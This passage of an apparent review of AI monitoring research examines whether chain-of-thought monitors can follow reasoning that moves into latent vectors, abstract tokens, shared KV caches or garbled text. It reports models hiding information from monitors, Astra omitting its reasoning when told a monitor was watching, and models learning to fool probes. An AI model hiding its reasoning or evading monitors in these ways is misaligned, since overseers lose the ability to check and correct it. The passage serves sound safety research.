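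The score is essentially the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% would score about 0.72, and one that flags everything would score 0.

In almost every setting, monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than those limited to actions and final answers, and they gained more from extra time to think. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. For most of the properties in these tests, then, a monitor that can't read internal states gets a considerably weaker signal when a model moves its reasoning out of the text.

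### Written and latent reasoning compared

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested how much a monitor loses when reasoning moves into vectors. They used four versions of Llama 3.2 1B. One answers immediately, one writes its reasoning, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reason in vectors. SIM-CoT is a variant of CODI that trains an extra decoder to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding vector.

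The monitor had to detect whether the model relied on a hint, which was an answer suggested in the user's message. The model counted as relying on the hint only if it would have answered differently without it, for example if it answered 164 with the hint but would have answered 170 without it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint. The suggested answer was always correct, because a wrong one would have made the task too easy. The model would seldom give that wrong answer by itself, so the monitor could just check whether the model's answer matched the hint.

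The original models didn't use hints consistently. CODI's accuracy on mathematics even fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the right answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all four versions to use hints and saved copies during training that relied on hints to different degrees.

They then trained two kinds of monitor on labelled examples. One was a language model that read text. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal states, here at the answer. The table gives their average AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random case of reliance higher than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The monitors were trained on GSM8K and ECQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. SVAMP and SIQA are similar sets that were not used in training.

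| Model | What the monitor reads | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Internal states | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Vectors translated by the logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Internal states | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
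| SIM-CoT | Answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Vectors translated by the logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Internal states | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning | Answer only | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No reasoning | Internal states | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

(The GSM8K and ECQA figures come from subtracting the reported changes from the scores on the new sets, so they may be off by 0.01.)

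On mathematics, a monitor that read the written reasoning did as well as one that read internal states. When the model relied on the hint, its answer contradicted the last line of its working 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. For example, the working might end in 170 while the answer was 164. The latent models write no working, but a monitor that read their vectors through the logit lens scored nearly the same.

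Written reasoning was little help on the everyday questions, where a model can find plausible reasons for almost any answer. The chosen answer was missing from the reasoning in 26% of cases with reliance and 7% of those without. When Ferreira and colleagues forced a mismatch by replacing the reasoning in the reliance cases with reasoning from random other questions, the score rose from 0.68 to 0.82. Translating the vectors didn't help on these questions either. SIM-CoT's decoder, which should have been the most readable, produced one uninformative phrase beginning with "People" for every vector.

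Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written or latent. Their results support this for hints. But copying a hint takes hardly any reasoning, and the probe did as well or better on the model that doesn't reason at all. The probe evidently detects something about how the model arrives at its answer, and it may also partly detect which questions are too hard for the model to answer without help. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a probe could follow a long hidden calculation.

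A probe also needs labelled examples of the behaviour, so someone has to know what to look for. Even then, the probe may not work on new data. On SIQA, the probe for SIM-CoT was barely better than guessing.

### Recovering the steps from latent vectors

The probe gives a score, but the reasoning steps themselves would often be more useful to a monitor. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, 2026) tried to recover these steps from Coconut and CODI models, using GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B versions of each. Like Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, they found that the models hardly need their latent vectors on logic puzzles, so they decoded the vectors only for mathematics problems.

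Dilgren and Wiegreffe began with problems whose solutions they knew. In one, a woman solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, so the steps give 30, 40 and 70. They took the ten most likely tokens for each vector and worked backwards from the answer, checking whether the numbers used in each step appeared before its result. For this problem, they found the whole solution in Coconut's vectors.

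Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete correct solution in the vectors for 65–93% of right answers, depending on the model, and for 24–36% of wrong ones. Solutions borrowed from other problems matched only 2–8% of the time, so the method doesn't match just any solution. In three of the four models, the vectors mostly held results rather than the numbers used to calculate them. When the search wasn't allowed to take those numbers from the question, it found complete correct solutions for only 8–17% of these models' right answers.

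A second method doesn't need the solution, which a monitor normally doesn't have. Suppose the top number for a vector is 81. The method looks for ways to get 81 from numbers in the question and earlier steps, and finds 2 × 51 − 21. It then changes the 51 in the question to 52 and runs the model again. If the vector now gives 83, the guess passes the check. The method makes three such checks per step and links the steps that pass into a complete calculation.

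On a subset of 460 problems, this method produced a verified calculation for 93% of Coconut's right answers with GPT-2 when each step had to pass one of three checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. Across the models, the method generally produced verified calculations for most right answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

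The method fails most often when something has gone wrong, which is when a monitor most needs it. But if a model's vectors normally give a readable calculation and suddenly don't, that failure is itself a reason to look more closely or to distrust the answer.

The checks show that the number in the vector depends on the question in the expected way, but not that the answer depends on that number. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational. The models also learned from written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble written steps. A model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining might be much less readable.

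### DiffusionGemma

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the readable part of the vectors is enough for a larger model to work. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds, rather than writing from left to right. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens and one vector per position. Each vector is a blend of possible tokens, like the soft tokens described earlier.

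If nobody can interpret what passes between the rounds, the upper bound on the model's opaque serial depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model it is based on. If people can interpret it, the figure is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the higher figure is about three times too large for normal use.)

To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues removed information from the vectors by keeping only the tokens with a probability above 3% and levelling out the rest. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then counted a remaining token as a guess at the final text if it matched or resembled a word that ended up at most ten positions away. On 800 user prompts, more than 85% of the remaining tokens were such guesses, even in the first rounds.

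This is stronger evidence than finding an 81 with the logit lens. The lens can show that a vector contains something readable, but the rest of the vector might matter more. In DiffusionGemma, the researchers discarded the rest and the model still worked. They couldn't account for some of the tokens, which might carry something else.

On OpenAI's monitorability tests, monitors did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, even though DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning. This may be partly because its answers run over many blocks, and only finished text can carry its reasoning from one block to the next. The comparison provides little evidence about deliberate misbehaviour, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one published test for it.

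The final text can leave out a step that the model used. Engels and colleagues asked for a sequence in which each number depends on the ones before it, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers and only then replaced it. A monitor can see the 3 only if it reads the intermediate rounds.

Engels and colleagues think DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transparency of written reasoning, but they warn against assuming the same of other latent models. DiffusionGemma's vectors are readable partly because its design ties them to the vocabulary. A different design, or a lot of reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result, could make the vectors much harder to read.

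### Translating internal states into sentences

The logit lens works for numbers and names, but a plan may not correspond to any single token. *LatentQA* describes a decoder, itself a language model, that takes another model's internal states and answers open-ended questions about them. It learns from a dataset of internal states paired with questions and answers, which is difficult to produce.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Kantamneni, kitft and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that uses two language models. The first receives a vector from the residual stream and describes it in words. The second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards them when the reconstruction is close to the original.

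Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the method needs the second model because nobody knows what a vector encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. If the second model, another copy of Claude, can rebuild the vector from the description, the description must contain much of the same information. Applied to a row of dots, the method might give a sentence such as "the model has worked out that b is 81", without anyone having to guess in advance that the model was doing arithmetic.

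Even when the reconstruction is good, the description may be incomplete or misleading. A plan might take up only a small part of the vector, so the first model could leave it out with little effect on the reconstruction. The two models could also, in principle, develop a private code, in which the wording gives the second model more information than it gives a human reader. This would be steganography within the monitoring tool itself. Kantamneni and colleagues report that the descriptions read as plausible and became more informative during training, which is some evidence against a private code. Engels and colleagues suggest such tools for future models whose vectors the logit lens can no longer read.

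A common objection to all these methods is that they may stop working as models grow. A more capable model could use concepts people have no words for, or spread its intermediate results in ways that prevent a simple decoder from recovering them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results offer a little support for this objection. When they moved from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to Llama, with 1 billion, the share of verified calculations in Coconut fell by up to 49 percentage points.

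For CODI, the same move from GPT-2 to Llama changed the share by at most 8 points, even though its vectors became much more spread out. Covering 90% of the probability typically took the top 5,000 tokens in Llama, compared with ten in GPT-2. So the training method seems to matter at least as much as size. Coconut also performed worse in Llama than in its published results, which may be related to its drop. Both models are tiny by current standards, and two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend.

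Reading internal states has another weakness that doesn't depend on size. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a model trained against a probe can learn internal states that the probe misreads, just as a model can learn to obscure its written reasoning. A developer who wants to rely on a probe therefore has to be careful about using it as a training signal.

### GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning

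Monitoring can become harder even when a model still writes a chain of thought. In results published in September 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its monitorability tests. It didn't ask either model to hide anything. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra at most chain lengths, although the gap narrowed as the chains got longer. Monitors that saw everything, including actions, also generally did worse with Astra.

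The main reason was that Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, so they left out evidence the monitor needed. In some tests, the gap mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of the same length.

Comparing chains of equal length helps to find the cause, but it understates the practical problem, because people choose an effort level rather than a number of tokens. At medium effort, Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's, and Astra scored lower in almost every test.

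In a test of destructive actions and one about patients' opinions on health questions, Astra stayed harder to monitor even in longer chains, so length doesn't fully explain the difficulty. OpenAI had changed something in the prompt that shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed independent of the change. Such unfaithful explanations don't require a long hidden calculation.

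Monitors that read only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but only part of the improvement came from Astra being more open. In two tests, its final answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. In the conference recap test described earlier, Astra hid the figures less well than Sol. Most of the remaining improvement came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra separately and could generally understand its raw reasoning, though Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models and used more unclear phrases. The reasoning summaries available to outside users were sometimes missing, in up to 80% of cases on long cybersecurity tasks. The institute didn't test whether Astra gets past monitors.

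OpenAI links the decline mainly to Astra's greater ability. The no-CoT time horizons suggest that Astra has less need to write its steps down. OpenAI also found that a model's control over its chain of thought correlates with its ability to work without written reasoning. It is fairly confident that neither direct grading nor architecture changes explain Astra's increased control.

This fits what OpenAI had expected in 2025. A larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its thinking can take place in its internal states. OpenAI trained models of different sizes and found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can often match a larger one working at low effort and be easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation to do this, and OpenAI calls the extra computation a monitorability tax.

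Critics doubt that ability alone explains the decline. They argue that the decline is larger than earlier trends would suggest and is concentrated in tests where the reasoning could count against the model, such as those on destructive actions and sabotage. They also suspect that the looped layers contributed more than OpenAI believes. OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models.

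In the sabotage test, the gap largely closed at longer lengths, which weakens the evidence from the pattern across tests. OpenAI's correlation doesn't identify a cause either, because something else in Astra's training could have improved both abilities. To tell the explanations apart, OpenAI would have to train comparable models with and without the looped layers, or with different kinds of reinforcement learning, and it hasn't published such a comparison.

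The decline also makes OpenAI's other results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may be better behaved, but a monitor that sees less of its reasoning could also miss more. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* similarly questions whether some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment is good news or a warning sign. OpenAI's monitors also read actions, so weaker monitoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of it comes from better behaviour.

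The results from the GPT-6.2 Astra system card mentioned earlier give no sign that the trend has reversed. OpenAI had said in September that further declines of this kind would soon leave it with much less confidence in its monitoring. It is working on monitors that read internal states and on ways to train models to be easier to monitor. It also says it won't accept a decline beyond a certain limit, which it hasn't disclosed, without other evidence that a model is aligned.

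## Which systems fall between the three kinds, and how can they be told apart?

Some models combine features of filler tokens, steganographic text and latent vectors, and some write text that could come from any of the three. To classify such a model, we need to know what carries an intermediate result, such as the 81 in the running problem, to the place where the model uses it, and we often can't tell this from the text alone.

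### Tokens with no human meaning

An abstract chain of thought looks like filler but can work more like written reasoning. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo of IBM Research add 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary, none of which stands for a word. Before it answers, the model writes a sequence of up to 128 of them, such as "C AE F A BB D". The software allows no other tokens until the model ends the sequence.

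The new tokens start with random embeddings, so the model has to learn how to use them. Training begins with three rounds, each in two stages:

1. The model gets a question, a written solution, a run of abstract tokens and the answer, in that order. The abstract positions can attend to the written solution but the answer can't, so anything useful in the solution has to reach the answer through the abstract positions.
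2. The written solution disappears. The model writes abstract tokens from the question alone and learns to give the right answer after them.

Reinforcement learning follows, with another language model grading the answers.

In the first round, the software picks the abstract tokens at random, so only the internal states at their positions can carry information, as with filler. Later, the model picks the tokens itself. A choice among 64 tokens can carry 6 bits, so two tokens are enough for the number 81, and that information re-enters the model at the first layer. After training, the model can therefore pass a result through the choice of tokens, the KV cache or both.

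The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The token counts are averages and include the answer.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| Questions and answers only | 85.8% | 394 |
| Written steps gradually removed | 88.6% | 169 |
| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
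| Abstract tokens, three rounds only | 88.0% | 173 |
| Abstract tokens, three rounds and reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 |
| Written reasoning and reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |

Abstract tokens score almost as well as written reasoning with less than a tenth of the tokens. But a model that learned to skip its written steps, with nothing in their place, got 88.6% even without reinforcement learning, so the abstract tokens may account for only a couple of points. A model that uses abstract tokens can also still write ordinary working in its answer. On AIME 2025 problems, such a model scored 24.4%, against 25.6% for written reasoning, but used 3,438 tokens on average. At most 128 of those were abstract, so it probably did much of its reasoning in the other 3,300 or so.

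Ramji and colleagues shuffled the abstract tokens to test whether their order matters, and accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.8%. They take this as evidence that the model combines the tokens somewhat as it would words. However, scrambling filler also lowered accuracy by about 10 points in Brauer and colleagues' experiments, so models may simply do worse on unfamiliar sequences.

The effect of vocabulary size is better evidence. With only one abstract token, the model gets the same training, but the only information its text can carry is its length. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, scores rose steadily as the vocabulary grew from one token to 64, then declined. This suggests that the choice of tokens contributes to the scores. It doesn't show that a particular token stands for a particular step, and the study didn't swap the tokens between questions. After reinforcement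 learning, the model used one token far more than any other, so some of the positions may well be filler.

To the extent that abstract tokens carry steps, they are encoded reasoning. The model chooses them to suit the question and the choice seems to matter, so they aren't just filler. Nor are they steganographic, since nobody would mistake them for text about another subject. Sheffield and colleagues count each abstract token as another opaque step because its meaning doesn't come from human text. By that count, 100 abstract tokens give the 60-layer example model the same opaque serial depth as 100 latent vectors, about 474,000, even though a vector can hold vastly more than the 6 bits of an abstract token.

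### Results that return through the cache

In an ordinary transformer, a result at a filler position can only move to higher layers. A looped model that shares its cache between loops can remove this restriction. Sharing also saves memory, because a standard cache stores separate keys and values for every loop, so ten loops need ten times the memory of one (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026).

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping and colleagues tried sharing cache slots between loops in their looped model, Huginn. They gave each token a fixed number of slots, $k$, and loop $i$ read and wrote slot $i \bmod k$. With 16 slots, for example, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored. Huginn hadn't trained with shared slots, but on a test of conversation it did no worse with four slots than with the standard cache.

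Maarten Baert noticed what this could mean for monitoring. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, takes a model with ten loops and five slots. Loops 1 and 6 share a slot, so once the model has finished a token, the slot holds what loop 6 stored. When the model starts on the next token, loop 1 looks in that slot:

$$\text{token } t,\ \text{loop } 6 \;\rightarrow\; \text{token } t+1,\ \text{loop } 1 \;\rightarrow\; \dots \;\rightarrow\; \text{token } t+1,\ \text{loop } 6 \;\rightarrow\; \text{token } t+2,\ \text{loop } 1$$

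Suppose the model has computed b = 81 by loop 6 at the first dot. At the second dot, it can start from 81 in loop 1, multiply by 3 and store 243 by loop 6. At the third dot, it can subtract 79. Each token adds about five loops to the chain, so 100 dots allow a chain of about 500 loops, although each token runs at most ten.

A model like this would appear to use filler and would carry its results in the KV cache, but its serial depth would grow with every token, as it does with latent vectors. Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning has to pass through the text wouldn't apply to it. So far this is only a possibility. Huginn's training didn't reward using the path, and training a model to use it would run into the same problem as with Coconut, because each position has to wait for the one before.

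Baert then built LatentMathBench, a test on which such a path would help. It gives the model starting values for a few variables and a list of random updates, such as b = b − d and then d = a + 1. Each line has a comment prompting the model to work out the new value as it processes the input. The model may write only the final value of one variable. Baert measured how many updates each model could follow while still getting half the answers right. GPT-6 Astra managed about four times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4.

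Some of Astra's lead came from shortcuts. Multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others, so a model can sometimes guess the final value without following every step. For example, if the last update divides a small number by a larger one and drops the remainder, the result is zero whatever came before. Baert therefore made one version with only swaps and another with only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. Every model did worse on these, but Astra still followed about three times as many steps as the others.

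Even the new versions don't measure serial depth directly. A model can combine swaps in pairs, as in the shell game, so a long list of swaps takes relatively few layers. The results also don't show that Astra shares its cache between loops. A model that used a shared cache perfectly would have no fixed limit, since every added line brings its own positions. Astra does have a limit, but small errors that build up from line to line would produce one even with a shared cache.

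OpenAI says that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would rule out a path of this kind if the figure covers a whole response, but Baert points out that OpenAI hasn't said whether it covers a whole response or only one token. One commenter replied that OpenAI's statements would be close to lies if Astra shared its cache this way. That makes such sharing less likely, but OpenAI could easily settle the question by describing the cache.

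### Garbled text

Training can also make an ordinary chain of thought hard to read. Suppose a model used to write "b is 81, so 3b is 243" and now writes "b vellum, thrice parting", then gives the right answer. There are at least four explanations:

- The odd words do nothing. The model may have copied the habit from another model's text, or training may never have penalised it.
- The words give the model extra positions, and dots would work as well.
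- The words are a code, in which "vellum" stands for 81.
- The words are shorthand that a reader with the right background could follow.

We can't tell which is right from how strange the text looks or how well the model performs. *Thinking Without Words* cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that improved even though its chains of thought mixed several languages, but a model can improve while writing some useless text.

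OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra leave the same uncertainty. The UK AI Security Institute expects that some, but not all, of the unclear phrases in Astra's reasoning would make sense with more context. It also has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning gets harder to read in the later turns of a long task. These findings about readability don't show whether Astra needs the text.

Opaque serial depth, at least in Redwood Research's version, doesn't help distinguish these cases, because Sheffield and colleagues count text as interpretable even when ordinary training has garbled it. If "vellum" is a code, a model that writes garbled text could reason in much the same way as one that writes abstract tokens, yet its measured depth over 100 tokens would be only a hundredth as large. Sheffield and colleagues also warn that a shallow model might learn skills from a deep one, including steganography,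 that it couldn't have learned alone. They recommend that companies disclose any training on a deep model's output.

### Astra's wooden desk

OpenAI also asked GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol about the "masked man on the white horse", a question Astra answered correctly after describing a desk and a mug. In their chains of thought, both models discussed the instruction to think about something else and then named a candidate, William Clark. Astra is much better at keeping a subject out of its text.

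That alone doesn't tell us how Astra found the answer. It could have used the words about the desk as extra positions or hidden a clue in them. Most likely it did neither, because it can answer much harder questions without writing anything first. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) gave Astra a question about Belgrade's airport, which bears an inventor's name. The model had to count the letters in that surname and name the chemical element with the matching atomic number. Astra got this right in all 20 attempts with no reasoning tokens, while Sol got it right in 30%.

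Another of OpenAI's examples shows that text can look odd without hiding anything. Astra solved a physics problem while alternating between capital and lower-case letters throughout its reasoning. The text is unpleasant to read, but it includes every step of the calculation.

### Comparisons that separate the explanations

Suppose a model writes a paragraph about ferns and then solves a problem like the one with a, b and 3b − 79. It could have known the answer before it wrote anything, used the paragraph as extra positions, or encoded its steps in the wording. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by running the same questions several times and changing one thing at a time. The table uses invented accuracies to show the pattern each explanation would produce. The figures in brackets, also invented, give the share of answers that match the changed value or the other question.

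| What stands before the answer | Answer available without text | Extra positions | Steps encoded in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| The same number of dots | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| The original paragraph | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| The paragraph with 81 changed to 82 | 90% (0%) | 70% (0%) | 15% (70%) |
| The paragraph with another question's internal states | 88% (0%) | 30% (35%) | 15% (60%) |

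The comparison with **no text** has to come first, because if the model already gets 90% without writing, there is little left for the text to explain. In that case, researchers need harder questions. Subramani made the airport question harder by describing Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube, and Astra's accuracy fell to 70%. Describing the Danube in turn as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace lowered it to 20%, where a gain from writing would be easy to see.

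It can be hard to make sure that a model writes down none of its reasoning. Some models reason in the answer when they can't reason before it. In tasks with tools, the model can also keep results in its commands. OpenAI once told Astra to attack a decoy server and mentioned that a monitor would read its chain of thought. Some successful attacks then contained tool calls but no chain of thought.

One test replaces the paragraph with neutral tokens, such as dots. In the invented example, dots raise accuracy from 40% to 70% if the model needs only the extra positions. If the steps are in the text, dots help much less than the paragraph does. But a model can also do badly with dots because it isn't used to them, so a difference between 45% with dots and 90% with the paragraph isn't proof of a code. A fern paragraph that the model wrote for another question is a better control, since it has the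 same style and length. If the model reads a code in the paragraph, it should often give the answer to that other question.

The instructions have to be the same in every run, because a fuller explanation of the task can raise accuracy on its own, as Schulz and colleagues found with the two-state task. The extra positions and the content of the text can also both contribute. If accuracy were 40% with nothing, 55% with dots and 90% with the original text, about 15 points would probably come from the extra positions and most of the other 35 from the content.

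**One changed value.** The researchers reword the sentence that encodes 81 so that it encodes 82, and the model continues from there. If the model relies on the text, it should now answer 3 × 82 − 79 = 167. The researchers need to count how often it answers 167, because a drop in accuracy could mean only that the edit confused the model. A low count doesn't rule out a code, since a model may recompute the first few values without the text, as Schulz and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen model did.

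This step requires knowing the code, and nobody does when the text is garbled. Researchers could still replace "vellum" with another of the model's odd words in many problems. If the answers changed each time as though b had a new value, that would be good evidence for a code. If they didn't change, "vellum" could still be one part of a longer code.

**Transplanted internal states.** In the last comparison, researchers keep the text the same but replace the keys and values at its positions with those from another question, as Brauer and colleagues did with dots. This distinguishes text that does nothing from text whose positions the model uses. It doesn't show whether the model uses the text as extra positions or as a code, because a model that decodes its own text also stores the result in the cached keys and values. To distinguish those two uses, researchers need to change the text and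 let the model compute new states.

A transplant can also mislead if the states already contain the finished answer. Researchers can check for this by giving the two problems different final steps. Suppose the states are transplanted from the running problem, where b = 81 and the answer is 164, into a problem where b = 60 and the question asks for 2b + 10. If the states contain b, the model should answer 2 × 81 + 10 = 172. If they contain the finished answer, the model should answer 164, and if the model ignores them, it should answer 130.

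Merely finding a value in the internal states is much weaker evidence. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a tiny looped model on a task whose input sometimes leaked a way to get the reward. Probes classified the internal states perfectly at every loop. But they did just as well on the model before its reinforcement learning, and even on the input embeddings, before the model had computed anything.

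A looped model with a shared cache would give the same pattern as ordinary filler in all five comparisons, but longer problems could separate the two. With ordinary filler, the number of steps a model can follow should level off as it runs out of layers, whereas with a shared cache it could keep growing with the number of dots. A developer can also test this directly by giving every loop its own cache slots. This removes the path back to the early loops without changing the model's parameters, so a large drop in performance on long problems would suggest that the model had been using that path. Huginn works with either kind of cache, so researchers could try this on an open model now.

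Outsiders can't run the whole sequence of comparisons on a closed model. They can usually ask for an immediate answer or put dots in the prompt, but they often can't edit the model's chain of thought, and they can't access its internal states. For GPT-6 Astra, only OpenAI can do the last two comparisons.
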